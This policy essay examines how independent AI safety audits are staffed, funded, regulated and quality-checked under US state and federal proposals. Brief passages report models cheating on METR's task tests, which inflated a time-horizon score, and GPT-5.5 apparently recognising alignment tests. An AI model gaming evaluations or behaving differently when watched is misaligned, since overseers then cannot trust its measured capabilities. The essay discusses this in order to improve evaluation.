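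Twenty business days is half the time in the worked example but far more than some assessors get. NPR reports that OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that SecureBio received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and noted in its disclosure that, according to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A team of six has 24 staff-days over four days and 120 over 20 days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

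Developers that sign the code also promise to use qualified outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, though they then have to allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it makes the promise weakest in a shortage, when many models may be waiting for a test. It also gives developers little reason to help new evaluators get started.

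#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first American law to require AI developers to buy independent audits. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026.

The audit duty covers "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins explain that the developer may pay the auditor but can't make payment depend on the results, and that neither may have a financial interest in the other.

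The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A consulting firm could perhaps meet this test with a few specialists on contract. In its review of other states' laws, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) notes that the law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No such standards or practices exist yet for AI audits.

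The audit is narrower than an evaluation of a model. The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail and decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes publishing a safety framework, following it, and reporting serious incidents, among other things. An auditor could probably do much of this by reading documents and interviewing staff, without running any tests. Because developers write their own frameworks, the auditor has less to check when a developer promises little.

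The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but slow the auditor's reading. If each document takes 25% longer to read, the auditor needs 100 days for reading that would otherwise take 80.

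Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must list the people involved, the methods and the information they reviewed. It doesn't have to state the fee or the number of staff-days, so readers can't easily tell a three-week audit from a six-month one. Including both figures would take almost no extra work.

The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A single level 2 audit costs about as much, so a fine alone gives a developer little reason to buy a thorough audit. The risk of bad publicity may be a stronger reason.

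#### California

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that set out who may call themselves a qualified AI auditor, but neither requires developers to hire one.

*SB 813* (full text at GovBuddy, 2026) creates "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognition and the procedures for withdrawing it. The agency must consider whether an applicant has sufficiently expert staff and manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO can take money from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as no payment depends on the result. Nobody yet knows what a reasonable market rate is, so the requirement probably won't prevent a very low fee.

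The bill changed a lot on its way through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces summaries of the earlier versions, and three of the provisions that disappeared would have affected resources:

- The first version would have given developers some protection in court. If a person sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person proved otherwise.
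- A later version would have let the state charge applicants and IVOs fees to cover its costs.
- Verification organisations would have reported every year on whether existing resources for evaluation were adequate.

Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Developers therefore have less to gain from paying for one, but they also can't rely on a cheap certificate to protect them in court. Unfortunately, the final law dropped the annual report on resources, which might have shown whether auditors thought they had enough time and money.

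The other law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A 2025 version limited an auditor's financial interest in the company it audited and set requirements for the contents of audit reports, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The agency estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law may cost more or less than that version, but the estimated annual cost equals the cost of 7 to 15 evaluations like the worked example.

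Earlier versions of California's 2025 laws on frontier models and companion chatbots required audits, but the final laws did not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thinks the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and to what standard. It quotes business groups that opposed AB 1405 as calling today's system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". Those groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but people who want more audits describe the system similarly.

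#### New York and other states

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Illinois law in most respects but does not require audits. Large developers have to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins calls a self-described policy commitment. A developer that used an assessor for two days could presumably comply by saying so.

Virginia has ordered a study of whether a system of verification organisations would be feasible and what effect it would have, according to DLA Piper (2026). CNBC reports that Connecticut has also taken steps towards such a system and that Massachusetts is considering independent safety evaluations more broadly.

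#### The federal bill and the White House accord

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI safety audits. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later. Both rely on licensed verification organisations. In October, CNBC still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal. OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the provision on verification organisations.

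The June draft gives the best idea of what such a law would require. Each large developer would hire a licensed organisation twice a year to check its compliance and the quality of its safety practices, and would have to provide records and access to staff in good time. CAISI would set the auditors' qualifications, review their results, discipline bad auditors and refer cases to the attorney general. This would add a lot of work for CAISI, which also has to test models itself. If Congress passed the law without increasing its budget, CAISI might have to move staff from testing models to supervising auditors.

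If a federal law passed, companies might not need separate state and federal audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois can accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules, including rules on audits. California's agency should likewise accept reports written for similar requirements where practicable. When auditors are scarce, auditing the same company separately for two governments would waste their time.

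For now the federal government relies on a one-page accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, a promise they could keep with almost any amount of testing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. CNBC notes that nobody has settled how to fund the outside evaluators, what access they should have or how they should report.

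### A shortage of auditors

The main risk of requiring audits by law is that demand for them will grow faster than the number of people who can do the work. Fees may then rise, standards may fall, or developers may have to wait.

How serious the shortage of auditors is depends on how much work each audit takes. If ten developers had a duty like the one in Illinois and each audit took 400 staff-days, the audits would need 4,000 staff-days, or about 18 people working full time. A field of a few hundred people could manage this. If a federal law required two audits a year of 1,000 staff-days each, the ten developers would need 20,000 staff-days, or about 91 people. Many of the few hundred specialists already work for governments, and conflicts of interest would rule out others. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise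 will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

Auditors can run short if too many audits happen at the same time. If all ten Illinois audits took place in the first quarter of 2028, when a busy team would have about 55 working days, the developers would need 73 auditors at once, compared with 18 if the audits were spread over the year.

Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors in the short term. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI researchers may lack experience of formal audits or the independence the law requires. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now, and suggests that cybersecurity audit firms could learn the other necessary skills by 2028. Developers that follow this advice may reserve the best auditors early, leaving less qualified ones for other developers.

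#### Higher fees

In an ordinary market, a higher price makes some buyers give up. Developers with a legal duty can't, so the fee has to rise until enough new auditors appear. As a rough model,

new fee ÷ old fee = (staff-days needed ÷ staff-days available at the old fee)^(1/*ε*)

Here *ε* measures how strongly supply responds to price. If *ε* is 0.5, auditors offer about 5% more work when the fee rises by 10%. Suppose developers need 20% more staff-days than auditors can offer at the old fee. The fee rises by 20% if *ε* is 1, rises by 44% if it is 0.5, and slightly more than doubles if it is 0.25. Nobody has measured *ε* for AI auditors, but it is probably low at first, because it takes years to train someone to find flaws in a frontier model.

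A large developer can easily afford to pay double for an audit. Non-profits and government institutes may be hurt more, because private auditors with more money can hire away their staff. A badly timed audit requirement might therefore leave governments with fewer testers of their own.

#### Lower standards

The fee may not rise if developers can meet the audit requirement by hiring weaker auditors. When the law sets no minimum effort and the developer chooses the auditor, an audit firm could charge $50,000 for 33 staff-days of document review and produce a report with all the sections the Illinois law requires. Evidence on financial audits suggests that fewer hours usually mean worse work. The law is needed most for developers that don't want a serious audit, since those that do would still pay for one.

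#### Delay

An annual compliance audit, as in Illinois, doesn't delay a model's release, but a requirement to test every model beforehand would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such a requirement, under which qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four kinds of risk and the government could block or reverse a release. If only three teams in the world could test properly for biological risks, and each test took eight weeks, they could complete about 19 tests a year in total. If ten developers each released three major models a year, 11 models would still be waiting to be tested at the end of the first year, and the backlog would keep growing.

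The government would then have to either hold back models that may be harmless or let some through untested. Both are bad for public support of the rule, so a duty to test models before release needs more testers from the start than an annual audit does.

### Easing the shortage

#### Phasing in

Illinois gave developers about 18 months between the signing of the law and the first audits. A framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would instead require developers to start using independent evaluators within six months of a law's enactment. That is enough time to hire existing assessors, but hardly enough to train new ones.

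California's criteria for recognising expert auditors are due by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins. If California takes until that deadline, developers will have to choose their first Illinois auditors before the criteria exist.

Phasing in audits also works better if the due dates are spread out. The state could assign each of the ten developers in the example a different month at random, which would bring peak demand much closer to 18 auditors than to 73. It could also start with the companies whose models pose the greatest risk and require a shallower audit in the first year.

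One argument against delaying mandatory audits is that models may improve faster than auditors learn. A long delay also helps only if audit firms use it to hire and train staff, and they will do that only if they believe the deadline will hold. Audit firms may also underinvest under California's approach, which recognises auditors without requiring audits, because they have little reason to build expertise that nobody has to buy.

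#### Accreditation

Accreditation is meant to keep out weak auditors, but in the short run it worsens the shortage of auditors by excluding some people who could do the work. Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of certification with endorsements for specialities. They would also let an auditing organisation bring in subcontractors or form a consortium when it lacks some of the expertise. A small biology laboratory could then work on an audit without meeting every requirement for running one.

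A state could also give new firms provisional licences, limit them to narrow audits, and repeat part of their work before granting a full licence. This seems better than requiring a long list of formal qualifications, since nobody knows yet which qualifications predict good work. But repeating the work requires skilled people, who come from the same small field as the auditors.

Whoever writes the criteria can also make them too easy. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know how the systems work, but their employers will later hire the auditors. The agency should therefore publish its reasons when it rejects a stricter criterion.

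#### Public assignment

None of the American laws lets the government assign auditors the way the researchers did in Gujarat. Assignment would remove the auditor's reason to please its client. It would also help ration scarce expertise, because an agency could send the best hacking team to the company with the most dangerous model, whereas in an open market the team goes to whichever developer pays most or books first.

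Pure random assignment would work badly with so few specialists. The agency could instead shortlist two or three suitable auditors who are available and pick one at random. The developer could object only if it showed a conflict of interest or a security problem. The agency would have to employ some experts itself to know which auditors were good and which were free. Developers may also fear that an auditor they didn't choose will leak secrets, which is a good reason to combine assignment with strict confidentiality rules.

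#### Cost-recovery fees

Illinois will charge each large developer a fee for a proportionate share of the cost of administering the law. The fee doesn't cover audits, which developers pay for separately. California's SB 813 ended up without a power to charge fees.

The effect of such fees depends heavily on who pays them. If 30 auditors had to cover the $5 million to $10 million a year that California's agency estimated its register would cost, each would owe $167,000 to $333,000 a year, which could easily drive small non-profits out of the market. If ten large developers paid instead, each would owe $500,000 to $1 million, which companies with revenue of more than $500 million can afford.

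Fees from developers could also pay for back-checks. Repeating two evaluations in ten, as suggested for a pooled fund, would cost about $100,000 per developer. This is probably the best use of the money, because a developer would then take a risk by hiring the cheapest auditor. The law should set the fees in advance and send them to the agency regardless of the agency's findings. It should also not tie the fees to deadlines, given the experience with drug reviews.

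A law that requires audits still needs a rule for when no qualified auditor is available. The European code lets the developer proceed with more caution. A government with its own testers could offer one of them, or it could postpone the audit by a fixed number of weeks and announce the delay, so that customers know the audit hasn't happened yet.

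## Judging whether an evaluation had enough resources

The audit report that Illinois will require doesn't have to give the fee or the number of staff-days, and most published evaluations have left out such facts too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. Only seven specified the assessors' resources, such as computing, time and level of access to the model. Only three gave details of the assessors' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly about people hired for human baselines. Many of the 20 were developers' own papers, so reports by outside assessors may be somewhat better. A board member or regulator can ask for whatever is missing.

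### Facts to ask for

| Fact | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-days planned and used | Whether the team had time for its plan | Staff may leave out unpaid hours, and a junior's day counts the same as an expert's |
| Calendar days with working access | How long the team had to find and correct its own mistakes | The total may include days when the team was waiting for something |
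| Model version, settings and safeguards | Whether the result applies to the released product | The same model can perform differently on another company's computers |
| Attempts and tokens per task | How rare a behaviour the test could catch, and how long the model could work | Many attempts at similar tasks add little |
| Scores at the token limit and at half of it | Whether a larger budget would have raised the score | A poor harness can also produce a flat curve |
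| Transcripts that people read, and how they chose them | Whether anyone checked the automatic scores | A quick skim counts the same as a careful reading |
| Access requested and refused | What the assessor couldn't check | An assessor that expects a refusal may not ask |
| Planned work dropped | Which conclusions are weakest | A modest plan leaves little to drop |
| Who paid, in money or free computing | Who could punish bad news | An unpaid assessor still depends on access |
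| The payer's share of the assessor's yearly income | How much losing the client would hurt | It leaves out contracts the assessor hopes to win later |

These numbers are most useful for exposing claims that can't be true. Reading 3,000 transcripts for half an hour each takes 1,500 hours, or about 188 staff-days. If a report says a team did this in 24 staff-days, something is wrong. But a team that worked all 188 staff-days may still have read the transcripts badly.

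A gap between planned and used days needs an explanation. If the team in the worked example planned 240 staff-days and used 180, its tools may have worked better than expected, or the developer may have ended the work early. An exact match isn't always reassuring, because auditors on tight budgets sometimes sign off steps they haven't completed.

The income share shows how large the fee is for the assessor. A $667,000 fee is a third of yearly income for an assessor that earns $2 million, but 3% for one that earns $20 million.

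A model's name may not be enough to identify what the assessor tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that providers may run the same model with a shorter context window or compressed weights. It recommends recording the provider and all the settings, and comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores.

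A reader with little time should first check which model version the assessor tested, what work they dropped and whether scores were still rising when testing ended. If the developer released a different version, or the assessor dropped the test on which the release decision depended, the rest of the report hardly matters. According to UK AISI, France's AI evaluation institute similarly advises assessors with limited resources to work out first which results are relevant to the decision.

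### Reporting standards

Several organisations have proposed standards for what a report should contain. The table compares OpenAI's recommendations of May 2026 and *Audit Cards* with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities.

| Fact | OpenAI | STREAM checklist | *Audit Cards* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-days | No | No | Time available |
| Calendar days | Running time of the test | Time to interpret the results before release | Time available |
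| Model version | Yes | Yes | System tested |
| Attempts and tokens | Both | Number of runs | Computing available |
| Scores still rising | Yes | Results under other test conditions | General limitations |
| Transcripts read | How the assessor checked for cheating and other problems | Whether anyone compared automatic grades with human ones | Independent review of methods |
| Access refused | No | No | Access granted |
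| Work dropped | No | No | General limitations |
| Payer | No | No | Funding and incentives |

OpenAI's list is the most detailed on computing. Besides tokens and attempts, it includes the cost of running the model and, where possible, the expected cost per success. OpenAI also asks assessors to report how many results the model's refusals affected, and to call a score a lower bound if it was still rising when the budget ran out.

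These requests are sensible, but they mostly concern what the assessor did with the model. OpenAI doesn't ask for a record of how much time and access the developer gave the assessor, although the developer has the most control over both. A developer could follow the whole list without revealing that it had given the assessor less than a week.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies and elsewhere before writing the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria, and a report gets zero, half a point or a full point for each. One criterion is how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, which would reveal whether testing finished just before launch. Another is whether the report says in advance what result would prove its conclusion wrong. In the paper's invented example, a score below 60% on a laboratory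 test would be strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous skill. Setting that threshold before the test prevents the developer from moving it afterwards.

McCaslin and colleagues count only what is in the report, so a reader doesn't have to search for details elsewhere. If a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report instead. But the score measures only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test.

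*Audit Cards* covers more of the assessor's circumstances, including its funding and how it was selected. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts. One said that resources such as time are hard to measure when the work is chaotic, and several wanted guidance on schedules before the work starts. Detailed reporting takes time that small assessors may not have, but an assessor that already keeps time sheets and run logs could fill in most of the list above in an hour or two.

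### Audit quality indicators

Financial regulators have tried something similar with audit quality indicators, figures such as staff workload that may reveal a weak audit before anyone finds an error in the accounts. In November 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, adopted two sets of disclosure rules. According to PrimeGlobal's *Regulatory rollbacks in US auditing* (2025), one set covered matters such as audit fees, and the other covered partner and manager involvement, workload, training hours and staff retention.

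The rules never took effect because the PCAOB withdrew them before the SEC gave its required approval, according to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025). Investor advocates had wanted such information for years to help them vote on a company's choice of auditor. Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* reported that it was unclear whether a revised version would appear in the next four years.

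CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Pulls Rules on Audit Firm Metrics* quotes some of the objections. The accounting firm EY thought the figures would be expensive to produce and that people would misinterpret or misuse them. KPMG said some of the figures didn't necessarily correlate with audit quality. Another critic wanted auditors to discuss the figures for each audit with the company's audit committee, which could put them in context.

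Both firms would have had to disclose the figures, but KPMG has a point. More hours usually go with better audits but don't guarantee them. Giving the figures only to a committee would work less well for AI, because the developer's board would learn how limited a test was while customers and governments would see only its conclusion. Publishing the figures would be better, with a paragraph in which the assessor explains anything unusual.

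### Reading one result

METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows how much facts like these matter. The table starts with the summary in OpenAI's recommendations because board members often see a developer's summary before the assessor's report. It then adds what METR has published about its usual methods and funding.

| Fact | OpenAI's summary | METR's usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-days | Not given | Several people check suspicious runs |
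| Calendar days | Not given | At least one to two weeks |
| Model version | "GPT 5.4", without settings | |
| Attempts and tokens | Not given | Six attempts per task, about 1,000 in all |
| Scores still rising | Not given | METR checks whether the model ran short of tokens |
| Transcripts read | People reviewed successes, number not given | Software and people look for suspicious runs |
| Access refused | Not given, but METR has had access to models' reasoning since GPT-5 | |
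| Work dropped | Not given | |
| Who paid | Not given | METR takes no payment but uses free tokens |
| Share of income | Not given | No cash from developers, but the tokens have a value |

The summary includes the most important fact, that human review cut the time horizon from about 13 hours to 6, but it doesn't give how many successes the reviewers read or rejected. Six hours is probably a fair estimate if they read every success, but if they read only a sample, some cheating may remain and the true figure could be lower.

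Readers can't fill all the gaps from METR's usual practice. METR normally schedules one to two weeks, but this test may have had a different amount of time, and readers can infer little about the token limit from six attempts per task. OpenAI was using the test to illustrate cheating, so it may have left out details that METR recorded. A board that had only the summary should ask for the full report before relying on the 6-hour figure.

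The same publication reports that GPT-5.5 showed signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of Apollo's samples and in none of the comparison samples, but it doesn't give the number of samples. With 25 samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 72%, while with 2,500 it would be between 50% and 54%.

### Checking the assessor's work

Assessors list their own resources, so somebody else should check some of the work even when the list is complete. An inspector can examine the records, another team can repeat some of the tests, or a second assessor can review the whole evaluation.

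#### Inspection

An inspector can find steps that nobody completed by comparing the report with the time sheets, run logs and transcripts, but only if the assessor kept good records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping full logs of the model's work and of any automatic grader, and labelling each run as a trial or a final test. Without those labels, an inspector can't tell whether the assessor ran the final test five times and reported the result it liked best.

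Bhaskar estimates in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* that the PCAOB inspected about 9% of audits of American listed companies in 2018. Its inspectors check whether the auditor followed the standards, not whether the accounts were right. Only about 5% of the faults they find affect the auditor's conclusion. An inspector of AI evaluations would probably also find many gaps in the paperwork that had not changed the result, and could approve a well-documented evaluation whose conclusion was wrong.

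#### Repeating a sample

Back-checks in Gujarat showed how many pollution readings were false. In the worked example, repeating 300 of the 3,000 model runs would cost $12,000. If the assessor reported a 40% success rate, an honest repeat on the same version should come within about 6 percentage points of it 95% of the time. A larger gap would suggest a fault in one of the tests. But a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs would have only a 26% chance of appearing in 300, so a small repeat can't confirm that a rare behaviour is absent.

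A second reader can check the first team's reading of transcripts in the same way. Reading 200 transcripts for half an hour each would take 12.5 staff-days and cost just under $19,000. The second reader should choose the transcripts at random and record their judgements before seeing the first team's.

#### A second assessor

A second assessor can review the evidence and reasoning for much less than the cost of a new evaluation. For an important decision, though, it may be worth paying two teams to search for flaws separately. Their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist:

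estimated total = (flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B) / flaws found by both

Suppose team A finds ten flaws and team B finds eight. If four flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together the teams have found 14 different flaws, so about six remain. If seven flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is about 11, and the teams have already found 11, so more searching would probably add little.

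Biologists use this method to count fish. In AI evaluations, it will usually underestimate the number of flaws, because some are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. It is still one of the few ways to estimate what an evaluation missed before something goes wrong.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. An individual buyer has little reason to pay for such a study when everyone else benefits too.

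### An experiment on inspections

Inspectors can't examine everything, so they usually concentrate on the riskiest work. Studies of real audits generally find that inspections are associated with better quality on average. Bhaskar ran a laboratory experiment on what happens to clients that auditors don't expect inspectors to choose.

The 105 participants were students playing auditors, and Bhaskar analysed the 96 who passed a comprehension check. In each of 20 rounds, every student had two clients, one with a 40% chance of having false accounts and one with a 20% chance. The student had to spend at least one unit of effort on each client and could spend up to six in total. More effort cost more but made the student less likely to miss false accounts.

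After each check, the student received a signal and decided whether to approve the accounts. A warning was right 90% of the time. The student lost 500 points for rejecting the accounts, and 6,000 for approving false accounts if somebody found out, which happened half the time. Approving after a warning therefore lost 2,700 points on average, so rejecting the accounts was the better choice.

Half of the students also faced a 50% chance of an inspection in each round, and the inspector chose the riskier client 95% of the time. Students paid a penalty for low effort, and at the end the experimenter read out everyone's penalties. Bhaskar set the amounts so that, with or without inspections, the most profitable strategy was to spend three units of effort on each client and always follow the signal.

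| Average result | Without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the riskier client | 2.57 | 3.38 |
| Effort on the safer client | 2.41 | 2.27 |
| Warnings ignored, riskier client | 10.3% | 6.0% |
| Warnings ignored, safer client | 8.8% | 14.2% |

Inspections clearly increased effort on the riskier client. Effort on the safer client did not change significantly, but students made worse decisions about it. The increase in ignored warnings was only marginally significant in the main experiment, though a similar preliminary study with 44 students found a larger increase. Among students who faced inspections, the difference between the two clients was clearer.

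Bhaskar suggests that inspections made students anxious and drew their attention to the client most likely to be inspected. Students who felt more pressure about the riskier client reported more nervousness, and nervous students ignored more warnings. But average nervousness was not significantly higher with inspections, so this explanation is less certain than the change in effort.

In another preliminary study, with 42 students, Bhaskar raised the effort limit from six units to seven, and both effects disappeared. This suggests inspections harm other work most when auditors are already short of resources, as many AI assessors are.

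The students had no professional training, the penalties were small and the inspector's choice was unusually predictable. But real auditors also try to predict inspections. Several partners and leaders at one of the largest accounting firms illegally obtained the PCAOB's inspection plans, which led to criminal prosecutions.

An inspector of AI evaluations should therefore choose some of them at random. If it has time for ten inspections a year, it could pick seven for their risk and three at random from the rest. The PCAOB has also added some random selection to its inspections, but Bhaskar warns that unpredictable inspections might make auditors more anxious. Giving assessors enough staff-days for all their work would address the cause more directly.

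### Does counting hours reward padding?

If buyers prefer reports with many staff-days, assessors may work slowly or record days that nobody worked. South Korea's experience with standard hours makes this a serious objection.

In Bhaskar's experiment, effort on the safer client hardly changed while decisions about that client got worse, so a record of hours would not have shown the problem.

Buyers should consider an assessor's hours together with evidence about its results. Suppose assessor A uses 240 staff-days and a second reader disagrees with 20 of its 200 transcript judgements, while assessor B uses 160 days and the reader disagrees with four. B did better work, and its low hours are a sign of efficiency. If the reader had disagreed with 20 of B's judgements, the buyer should ask whether B had too little time. Assessors also have less reason to pad their hours when extra days don't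 improve their reputation.

Later incidents are more direct evidence that an evaluation missed something, but they are too rare to use for ranking assessors. In the worked example, the chance of a serious flaw is 10%. The full team finds the flaw 62% of the time, so it misses a flaw in 3.8% of evaluations. The team cut to 129 staff-days finds it 29% of the time, so it misses a flaw in 7.1%. After 20 evaluations, the full team would still have a 54% chance of having missed at least one flaw, while the smaller team would have a 23% chance of having missed none. Some missed flaws may also never cause a visible incident.

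A buyer can learn more by investigating each incident. The investigator should find out whether the flaw was within the agreed scope, whether the assessor tested the version that failed, and whether the assessor had asked for time or access that it didn't get. If the assessor asked for four weeks and the developer gave it four days, replacing the assessor won't prevent the next incident.
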